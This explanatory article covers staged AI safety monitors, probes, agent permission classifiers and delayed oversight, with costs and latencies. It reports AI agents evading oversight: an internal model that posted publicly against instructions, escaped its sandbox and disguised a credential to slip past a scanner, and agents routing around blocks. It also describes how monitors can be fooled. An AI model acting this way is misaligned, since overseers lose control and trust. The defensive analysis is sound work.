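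- **Acceptance.** vLLM counts drafted and accepted tokens, but their ratio is lower than *a*, because each rejection also discards the tokens after it. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the counters would show about 59%.
- **Requests in progress.** The operator can compare this number with the break-even batch size.
- **Time to a complete verdict.** The 99th percentile matters most for a blocking check. Acceptance varies between requests, much more for n-gram drafting than for EAGLE, so the slowest checks may gain less than the average one.
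- **Changed verdicts.** The operator should run the same labeled items with and without speculation, and also twice without it. Rounding can change a few verdicts between two ordinary runs, so only changes beyond that number count against speculation.

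## Running monitors in stages

Fast chips and speculative decoding shorten each check. Staged monitoring makes most of the expensive checks unnecessary, because a cheap monitor screens everything first.

### The cost and delay of two stages

Suppose the cheap monitor costs *c*₁ per item, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap monitor passes on a share *p* of all items. The expected cost per item is

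*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula to compare monitors in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They measure the pass-on rate only on harmless items, because harmful ones are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the total cost.

If the cheap monitor costs a third as much as the expensive one and passes 10% of items on to it, the pair costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the expensive monitor on everything. The cheap monitor accounts for about 77% of that, so replacing it with an even cheaper one could save a lot, while passing on fewer items would save little.

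The average delay follows the same pattern. If the two monitors take *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds, the average item waits *t*₁ + *p* × *t*₂, but an item that the cheap monitor passes on waits *t*₁ + *t*₂. Suppose the cheap monitor takes 0.4 seconds and the expensive one takes 4.3, as the 200-token verdict did at 50 tokens a second. With a pass-on rate *p* of 5.5%, the average wait is 0.64 seconds, while passed-on items wait 4.7 seconds.

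If 99% of checks must finish within the latency budget and a monitor is too slow to meet it, staging helps only when the earlier stage passes on fewer than 1% of checks to that monitor. If it passes on 5.5%, an agent run with 36 checked actions has an 87% chance of waiting for the slow monitor at least once, assuming the flags are independent.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous generation used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's output. The compute figures below are relative to that generation's compute, which is set at 100.

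Anthropic first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, because some outputs look harmless without the request that prompted them. Compute rose to 150, since a larger model now had to read the output as well.

The next version put a smaller model, which used about a third as much compute, in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller model passed on about 10% of traffic, and total compute fell to 27.8. Staging accounted for less than half of that improvement. An updated classifier and a more efficient pipeline had already cut compute about threefold, from 150 to 50, and the smaller model cut it by a further factor of 1.8. As the formula predicts, the smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

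In the final version, a probe replaced the smaller model. Since a probe uses almost no compute, this cut the figure by 77%, from 27.8 to 6.4. The probe also passed on only 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the figure to 3.5, matching what Cunningham and colleagues report.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
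| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the monitor scored real traffic without acting on its verdicts. Comparing this rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its original 2025 system overstates the improvement, because Anthropic's later implementation of that design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate versions also refused less than the final one. With the probe, the system needed far less compute, but it didn't refuse less.

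The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier and the system refused 0.05% of traffic, so the system cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe flagged. A cheap monitor can be this oversensitive because its flags only trigger a second check. But if the system holds back output during that check, nearly all the users it delays will have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The percentage is higher when the monitored model is smaller. For a model that needs a fifth as much compute, the same exchange classifier would add about 5%.

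The vulnerability counts come from paid testers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found one serious vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. This is good evidence that the saving didn't make the system less robust, but weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the previous version. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

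### How a probe scores text

For each token, the watched model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. A linear probe, the type Anthropic uses, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

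The sum is a score for how harmful the exchange looks at that token. A single odd word can produce a high score by accident, so the system keeps a running average:

new average = *α* × current score + (1 − *α*) × previous average

An exponential moving average of token scores requires storing only one number between tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens score 0, suspicious ones score 1, and *α* is 0.5, so each new score counts as much as the previous average. One suspicious token raises the average from 0 to 0.5, and the next ordinary token lowers it to 0.25. Four suspicious tokens in a row raise it from 0 to 0.94, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag the run but not the isolated token.

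Training such a probe is harder than running it, because Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may start exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening toward 50%. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless, and confident false alarms are penalized heavily.

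On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it is better suited to choosing which exchanges need a second check than to refusing requests on its own. When the probe sends an exchange for that check, the system averages the probe and classifier scores with nearly equal weight, partly because probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

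A probe's scores may take almost no compute to calculate, but waiting for them slows the model's output. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this slowdown on Beam, a model from Reflection AI. Their system released each token only after its score had arrived. With 64 users on four GPUs, the probe reduced throughput by 4.8% and raised the median time to first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The extra 97 milliseconds hardly matters in chat, but it would take up a large part of the 250 milliseconds available in a voice product.

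Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the throughput loss to 0.6%, but the operator pays for 25% more hardware, so throughput per GPU falls by about a fifth. Sharing the existing GPUs is cheaper unless the fifth has other work to do.

### Other staged systems in production

Google also uses probes to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a design with two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and only the requests in between go to a language model. Unlike Anthropic's design, this one flags obvious attacks without waiting for a second check, but it leaves the probe's confident mistakes uncorrected.

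With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing, the formula implies a pass-on rate of about 2%. Accuracy was highest at a pass-on rate of about 8%, although the differences were small compared with the measurement uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

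OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a staged system in which probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, monitor the two larger GPT-5.6 models as they generate text. If a probe detects a likely problem, the system pauses the stream to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Streaming then resumes or stops for good. Readers may not notice a short pause halfway through an answer, because they still have text on the screen to read.

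OpenAI also scans all GPT-5.6 conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then checks those that do for rule violations. The classifier's task is easier because it doesn't require distinguishing defenders from attackers. But almost all of a security company's traffic would presumably go to the second tier, so staging would save little there.

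On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. In every round of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found, often within hours, attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards that worked across many tasks. Its testers could see far more of how the monitors worked than a real attacker could. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks they reported, but the Institute expected to find similar ones. OpenAI later wrote that preparing its Astra model for release required stronger protections against cyber abuse.

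### Agent-Sentry

Staging also works for agents' actions, and the cheap stage doesn't have to be a probe. Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, present a defense against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack an agent. It checks each action in up to three steps:

1. A small statistical classifier examines where the action's inputs came from, for example the user's request or an outside email. It allows the action if it puts the chance of an attack below 33%, blocks it at 66% or above, and passes on anything in between.
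2. A program compares sensitive values, such as account numbers, with a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are known or come from a source it can verify.
3. A language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

The classifier settled 96.1% of decisions and the list another 0.8%, which left 3.1% for the model judge. Each call to the judge took about 1.2 seconds, and an average run contained two actions. Sending every action to the judge would add 2.40 seconds per run, but with staging the average added delay was 0.073 seconds, about 33 times less.

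That average combines two very different delays. About 94% of two-action runs would never need the judge and would lose less than a hundredth of a second. The other 6% would wait at least 1.2 seconds, as they would without staging. An operator planning for the slowest 1% of runs should therefore budget for the full judge call.

The staged system was about as accurate as the judge alone with a carefully tuned prompt. It blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs, while the judge blocked 95.4% and allowed 98.0%. The judge did much worse with an untuned prompt, so the cheap steps also make the system less dependent on one well-written prompt.

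Those results came from the kinds of tasks the classifier was trained on. When Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on two existing benchmarks without retraining it, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. The classifier can block an action without consulting the judge, so the judge could not correct it when it blocked legitimate but unfamiliar work. An operator with little data from its own agents should probably let the classifier allow actions or pass them to the judge, but not block them.

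### Staging compared with faster chips

In Anthropic's system, staging cut compute from about 50 to 3.5, or roughly 14-fold. OpenAI advertises a similar speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, but usually charges six times the Standard price for it. Staging reduces both the bill and the average delay, while fast inference shortens the delay but raises the bill.

Staging is therefore what made it affordable to use several monitors. Suppose an almost free probe sends 5.5% of items to each of five expensive monitors. The total cost is about 0.28 times (0.055 × 5) the cost of running one expensive monitor on everything. Without staging, five monitors would cost five times as much as one, or 30 times as much if the operator also paid six times the price for speed. The timing also supports this, since Anthropic tested its final system in December 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced Ultrafast.

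Fast inference helps with the one delay that staging can't reduce, which is the wait for items that the cheap monitor passes on. Suppose GPT-6 Luna reads every item and gives a one-word verdict, then passes 5.5% of items to GPT-6 Astra for a 200-token verdict. The table below uses the earlier prices, 2,000-token items and 0.3 seconds of overhead per call. The assumed output speeds for Astra are 40 tokens a second at Standard and 320 at Ultrafast.

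| Scheme | Cost of 1,000 checks | Wait for most items | Wait for passed-on items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra Standard on everything | $30 | 5.3 s | – |
| Astra Ultrafast on everything | $180 | 0.9 s | – |
| Luna, then Astra Standard | $1.85 | 0.3 s | 5.6 s |
| Luna, then Astra Ultrafast | $10.10 | 0.3 s | 1.2 s |

The scheme with Luna and Astra Ultrafast costs a third as much as running Astra at Standard speed on everything, and even its slowest checks are over four times faster. An operator who can tolerate a few seconds' wait would do better to save the extra $8.25 for Ultrafast or spend it on more monitors. Using five copies of Astra at Standard speed would bring the staged total to $8.45.

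### Harm that the cheap monitor misses

The expensive monitor can catch only what the cheap monitor forwards to it. If the cheap monitor forwards 900 of 1,000 harmful items and the expensive one catches 95% of those, the system catches 855. The expensive monitor alone might have caught 950. Improving the expensive monitor can't raise the staged total above 900.

Attackers can exploit staged monitoring by targeting the weaker monitor. In their earlier work on low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that two stages sometimes slightly outperformed the high-compute classifier alone, because the low-compute one removed some of the other's false alarms. They warn that this advantage may disappear if an attacker learns to get past the first stage reliably.

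Probes can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them, if the input is much longer than their training examples. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of ordinary code. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because a few suspicious tokens barely changed the average. The probe they chose instead scores a prompt by its highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, and missed only 3%. Testing the averaging probe only on short prompts would not have revealed this problem.

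Lowering the cheap monitor's threshold catches more harm but raises the pass-on rate. When Anthropic put its smaller model in front of the exchange classifier, it set the threshold so that the smaller model flagged the vast majority of known attacks. Operators can also send a random 1% of cleared items to the expensive monitor as a delayed check. With a 5.5% pass-on rate, this adds about 17% to the expensive monitor's workload, but only half that percentage to its cost if the sample runs at batch prices. Harm is usually so rare that a random sample will contain very little of it, so operators should also run known attacks through the cheap monitor regularly.

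### A pass-on rate that rises

A threshold set on one kind of traffic may pass a very different share of another kind to the next stage. In Agent-Sentry, the share of decisions that reached the judge ranged from 1.0% for a banking agent to 15.0% for a shopping agent, whose legitimate actions more often used values from outside sources. When Sequeira and colleagues replaced the statistical classifier with hand-written rules, the overall share rose from 3.1% to 31.0%.

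Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. At that threshold, it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions in their deployment data and about 19% in a small, difficult set from a security-testing company. They tested the probe on its own, but if it were the first of two stages, it would pass these shares of harmless traffic to the second.

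When the first stage costs almost nothing, passing twice as many items to the expensive monitor roughly doubles the total cost. The delay can grow even faster if that monitor runs on its own server. By the earlier queueing formula, a check takes 1.7 times as long at 40% load as on an idle server. Doubling the arrivals raises the load to 80%, and a check then takes five times as long as on an idle server. A check that used to fit the latency budget could then time out, and a system that blocks on timeout would refuse harmless requests.

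The operator can bring the pass-on rate back down by raising the threshold, but more harm may then go undetected. It is safer to track the rate for each type of traffic, keep spare capacity on the expensive monitor, and find out what changed before adjusting the threshold.

### Who can use a probe

API customers usually can't attach their own probes, because they don't have access to the model's activations. They may benefit from the provider's probes, but those enforce the provider's rules on topics like weapons and cyberattacks. They won't stop a shopping agent from issuing a refund that breaks the shop's policy.

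Companies that host an open model themselves have access to its activations, but serving software such as vLLM mixes tokens from many users in each pass. *Undercurrent* (2026), an open-source library, tracks which activations belong to which request and can stop a response when a probe flags it. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for running their probe in vLLM and SGLang.

The operator still has to train the probe. Alfano and colleagues used about a million labeled passages, and accuracy was still improving with more data. A probe also works only with the model it was trained for, so an operator who changes models needs a new probe and new tests. OpenAI, for example, trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

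API customers can use a small language model as the first stage, as in the Luna example. For agents, they can also build a classifier like Agent-Sentry's, which needs only a record of the agent's actions and where their inputs came from. That classifier and its list of known values together took less than 10 milliseconds per run. The agent itself reports the source of each value, and a hijacked agent might report it wrongly, so Agent-Sentry compares those reports with the text the agent actually read.

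## Deciding which agent actions to check before they run and which afterwards

A sensible rule is to check an agent's action before it runs when the harm would be hard to undo, and afterwards when someone could easily reverse it.

### What counts as reversible

Calling an action reversible requires saying for how long. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on agents, defines the reversibility window as the time in which someone can still undo an action before doing so becomes harder. A delayed check and the time someone needs to react to it must both fit inside that window. Besanson's own example is a check before the action runs, in which a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager's decision and the system refuses it if nobody answers.

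You often can't tell from a command's name whether its effects are reversible. For example, "git reset --hard" throws away changes that a developer hasn't committed to version control, but it does no damage if everything has been committed. Similarly, uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one can be a leak.

Publication is especially hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack but also opened a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public GitHub repository. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but several people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own work.

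For reversible actions, the choice depends on how the time the agent spends waiting for checks compares with the time needed to undo any harm. A one-second blocking check on each of 1,000 edits makes the agent wait about 17 minutes. If one of those edits is harmful and takes an engineer ten minutes to undo, checking afterwards is probably better, even though the engineer's time costs more than the agent's. If the repair takes a day, checking first is clearly better.

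### Three tiers in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement, as it stood in March 2026, that sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules.
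2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them through version control.
3. Everything else waits for a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The second tier applies the rule about reversibility. This leaves a gap, because an agent could write a harmful script as an ordinary edit and then run it. But running the script is a third-tier action, and the classifier is instructed to judge what the script would do, even if the command that starts it looks harmless.

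In the first tier, many users had written allow rules broad enough to permit almost any code, such as one that approves every Python command. Auto mode ignores these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March) that works in two stages. It first answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it receives the same prompt with a different final instruction and reasons before it decides.

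Almost all of the second prompt is therefore already in the cache, which a separate, rarely used second monitor often can't count on.

With the earlier assumptions of 0.3 seconds of overhead and a 200-token verdict at 50 tokens a second, most actions would wait 0.3 seconds, which fits easily within the one-second budget for a ten-second agent step. Flagged actions would wait 4.6 seconds, which exceeds it. At 300 tokens a second, a flagged action would wait about 1.3 seconds.

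### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes all the agent's explanations and tool outputs.

Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, the agent can't talk it into approving an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to it. The classifier doesn't see tool output either, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. Those instructions can still reach the agent, so a separate probe scans tool output and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds something suspicious.

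In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Because of this restriction, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment that affect whether an action is reversible, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work.

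### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the March version on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

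The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged. Because reasoning makes the classifier more permissive, an operator who cares more about misses than interruptions might reasonably skip the second stage for a few especially destructive commands.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier would accept this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the prompt to fix this, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits. Faster inference wouldn't obviously help either, because the second stage already reasons about consent and sometimes gets it wrong.

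The 17% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

### Auto mode compared with people

Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on what people would have caught. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited the testers, ran the study and recorded their decisions. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

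The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

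A tired human reviewer adds almost nothing to the auto mode classifier. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

These testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, whereas the 52 overeager actions involved subtler questions of consent. Still, the study shows that people stop reading when almost every request is harmless. Outside the study, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay attention when a question is rare and substantial.

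Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users choose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions contain the riskier work.

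Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and stopped charging those subscribers for the classifier's tokens. In late October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### False blocks in a long session

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session gives it many chances. If 200 harmless actions reach the classifier and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

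1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The first stage alone would produce about 17 false blocks in the same session. If each one ended the session, an agent could hardly finish a long task.

Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent as the result of its tool call, along with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After a false block, the agent usually needs one extra attempt, which takes perhaps ten seconds, and the user may never notice. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

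The same arrangement makes the number of refusals hard to interpret. Gusto found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of harmless sessions with 26 checked actions each would also contain a refusal. Somebody has to read a sample of the refusals to find out how many were justified.

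Returning a refusal to an agent also carries a risk, because the agent may look for another way to reach the same harmful result. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running internal model for using a credential, the model disguised the credential and wrote that it was doing so to keep the scanner from recognizing it.

The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of customer-service agents in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey rates most of the field's main claims at its lowest level of certainty. The result is still a good reason to count completed tasks as well as blocked actions when testing a monitor. The limits of three and 20 refusals at least restrict how long an agent can keep trying.

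### The objection to model calls inside checks

Auto mode's basic design conflicts with Besanson's *SARC*, which holds that a check should take no longer than the tool call it guards, and never as long as a model call. *SARC* calls a check that needs another language model "structurally suspect" because it doubles the delay per step and has the same unpredictability it is supposed to limit.

Besanson prefers checks that a program can evaluate exactly, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit or an account has the right permission. When a check requires judgment about language, Besanson recommends training a small deterministic classifier to imitate that judgment.

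The objection about delay assumes that the monitor takes as long as the agent, or tens of seconds by Besanson's estimate. Auto mode's first stage writes only one token. If that takes 0.3 seconds, it would add 3% to a ten-second step. The objection is stronger against the second stage, which at 50 tokens a second would add almost 50% to the same step, but only about 8.5% of harmless actions reach that stage. Faster inference weakens this part of the objection further.

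The argument about unpredictability is stronger. A spending limit applies the same way every time, while a language model can approve a command once and block it later because the user phrased the request differently. But a consistent rule can be wrong every time, and no simple rule can determine whether a request to "clean up old branches" covers the branches on a shared server.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines nine fixed rules, a search for sensitive values such as passwords, and a small statistical model. The monitor reads an agent's plan and can allow it, block it, ask the user to confirm it or ask the agent to revise it. On one ordinary processor core, the median decision takes 0.205 milliseconds, and 99% take less than half a millisecond.

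The team compared it with GPT-4o, a much older model than those on sale now, using 200 plans designed without reference to the rules. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful plans caught, and its maximum is 1.

| Monitor | F1 score | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | 0.881 | 0.0002 s |
| GPT-4o | 0.956 | about 1.2 s |

The rules look close to the model on F1, with almost none of the delay. However, F1 barely reflects false alarms when most of the test items are harmful, as they were here. Of the 35 plans that should have run without interruption, NEXUS allowed only 19, blocked three and asked the user about the other 13.

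These plans were designed to be difficult, so ordinary work should trigger fewer interruptions. Even at a tenth of that rate, NEXUS would interrupt a session of 200 harmless actions about nine times, while auto mode, at its reported rate, would interrupt it less than once. An operator who chose NEXUS for its speed would lose far more time to unnecessary questions than to the 1.2 seconds the model takes per plan.

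NEXUS did worst on AgentHarm, a benchmark that often pairs harmful and harmless requests that use the same tools. Half of the examples were harmful, and so were 51% of the plans that NEXUS flagged, which is hardly better than flagging plans at random. NEXUS didn't receive the text of the request, so it couldn't take into account what the user wanted. Hossain and colleagues present NEXUS as one layer among several and suggest combining a fast filter with a model as judge.

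Auto mode already works roughly like this, with fixed rules for the first two tiers and a model for questions of consent. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, add their own rules that refuse the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Besanson's advice seems right for limits someone can write down exactly. Training a small classifier for the rest is riskier, because it may block legitimate but unfamiliar work, as Agent-Sentry's did.

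### Delayed checks at OpenAI

Some harm can't be detected from any single action. An agent that reads a password file, opens a network connection and compresses a folder may be doing ordinary maintenance or preparing to steal data. After its long-running model got around several restrictions, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the entire run so far and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

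A monitor that reviews whole runs can work even if it is slow. The model that published its results on GitHub took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A check that reported back within 30 minutes could have stopped the model before it got out, if its early attempts already looked suspicious.

OpenAI had long monitored its internal coding agents, and in August 2026 it extended monitoring to much more of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that runs probes on every token the model produces and sends suspicious activity to a series of increasingly expensive automated investigators. These read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble.

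For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

All this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Anthropic's staged safeguards for chat use about 1%, but they check single exchanges rather than long runs.

Stopping a job takes time too. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the inference software then rejects the job's next request for tokens. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. If Control Room fails, the software rejects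 every request. Monitors can also pause a job directly, without waiting for a person, when the risk is high enough.

Such delays are tolerable because OpenAI tries to keep the agent's actions reversible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, puts sandboxes first among its safeguards for research. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), models train without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the network. An agent that reaches the internet might do lasting harm, unlike one that deletes files in a disposable copy of a system, so network access triggers the automatic stop.

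### Heavy schemes where minutes are available

An operator who can wait 30 minutes can already run almost any of the schemes in the earlier examples on ordinary hardware. The slowest, a turn-taking debate with 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, took about five and a half minutes at 50 tokens a second.

Code review suits such schemes because a coding agent's changes affect a product only once someone merges them. Several reviewing agents can examine a pull request while its author does something else. An engineer at Nuro, for example, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Even an hour of review would not have delayed anyone.

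Suppose five agents each read 100,000 tokens of code and write 10,000 tokens, mostly reasoning. A sixth then reads the same code and a 1,000-token report from each of the others, and writes another 10,000 tokens to remove mistaken findings. Together, the six agents use 605,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens. The table below uses the prices and speeds given earlier for GPT-6 Astra and leaves out caching, overhead and any tests the agents run.

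| Service | Time for one review | Cost of one review |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, Standard | 8.3 minutes | $9.05 |
| Astra, Ultrafast | 1.0 minute | $54.30 |

Paying $45 to save seven minutes makes sense during an outage, when engineers need to release a repair quickly. For ordinary pull requests it would be a waste, and the same money would pay for five more reviews at Standard speed. GPT-6.1 Sol would do the original review at Standard speed for $1.81. How much the additional reviewers would find is still an open question.

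### Faster agents do more before a delayed check reports

Faster inference makes delayed checks less safe in one respect, because the agent gets more done before anyone stops it. If a step takes *m* seconds of model time and *t* seconds of tool time, an agent working continuously completes

*D* / (*m* + *t*)

actions during a delay of *D* seconds. Suppose tools take 2 seconds per step and faster chips cut model time from 8 seconds to 1. A step then takes 3 seconds instead of 10.

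| Delay before the agent stops | Actions at 10 s per step | Actions at 3 s per step |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (halting a job) | 3 or 4 | about 12 |
| 30 minutes (issuing an alert) | 180 | 600 |
| 1 hour (alert, then a decision by people) | 360 | 1,200 |

To limit the faster agent to 180 actions, the operator would have to cut the 30-minute delay to nine minutes. Faster inference can shorten the automated investigators' part of the delay, but not the half hour that people have to assess a serious alert, which then becomes the main source of exposure. Running agents in parallel multiplies the number of actions again. The engineer at Nuro often has three or four sessions open, and four fast ones would complete 2,400 actions in 30 minutes.

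Later actions may also depend on earlier ones. Undoing a bad change to a database is easy if nothing has used the data since, but much harder after 600 more actions. When an operator speeds up an agent, some actions that were safe to check afterwards may therefore need a blocking check. Faster monitors shorten the delay these checks add, and automatic pausing reduces the risk from actions still checked afterwards.

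### Monitoring is becoming harder

All of these checks depend on a monitor recognizing harm from what it reads, and there is evidence that this is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

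One such property is that models write down their reasoning when a problem is hard. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the institute's figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning could therefore miss a good deal of planning.

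Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out unprompted.

Another experiment used a monitor that reads only actions, as auto mode's classifier does. Researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the escapes Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's test runs. Researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure doesn't predict how often the released model would escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

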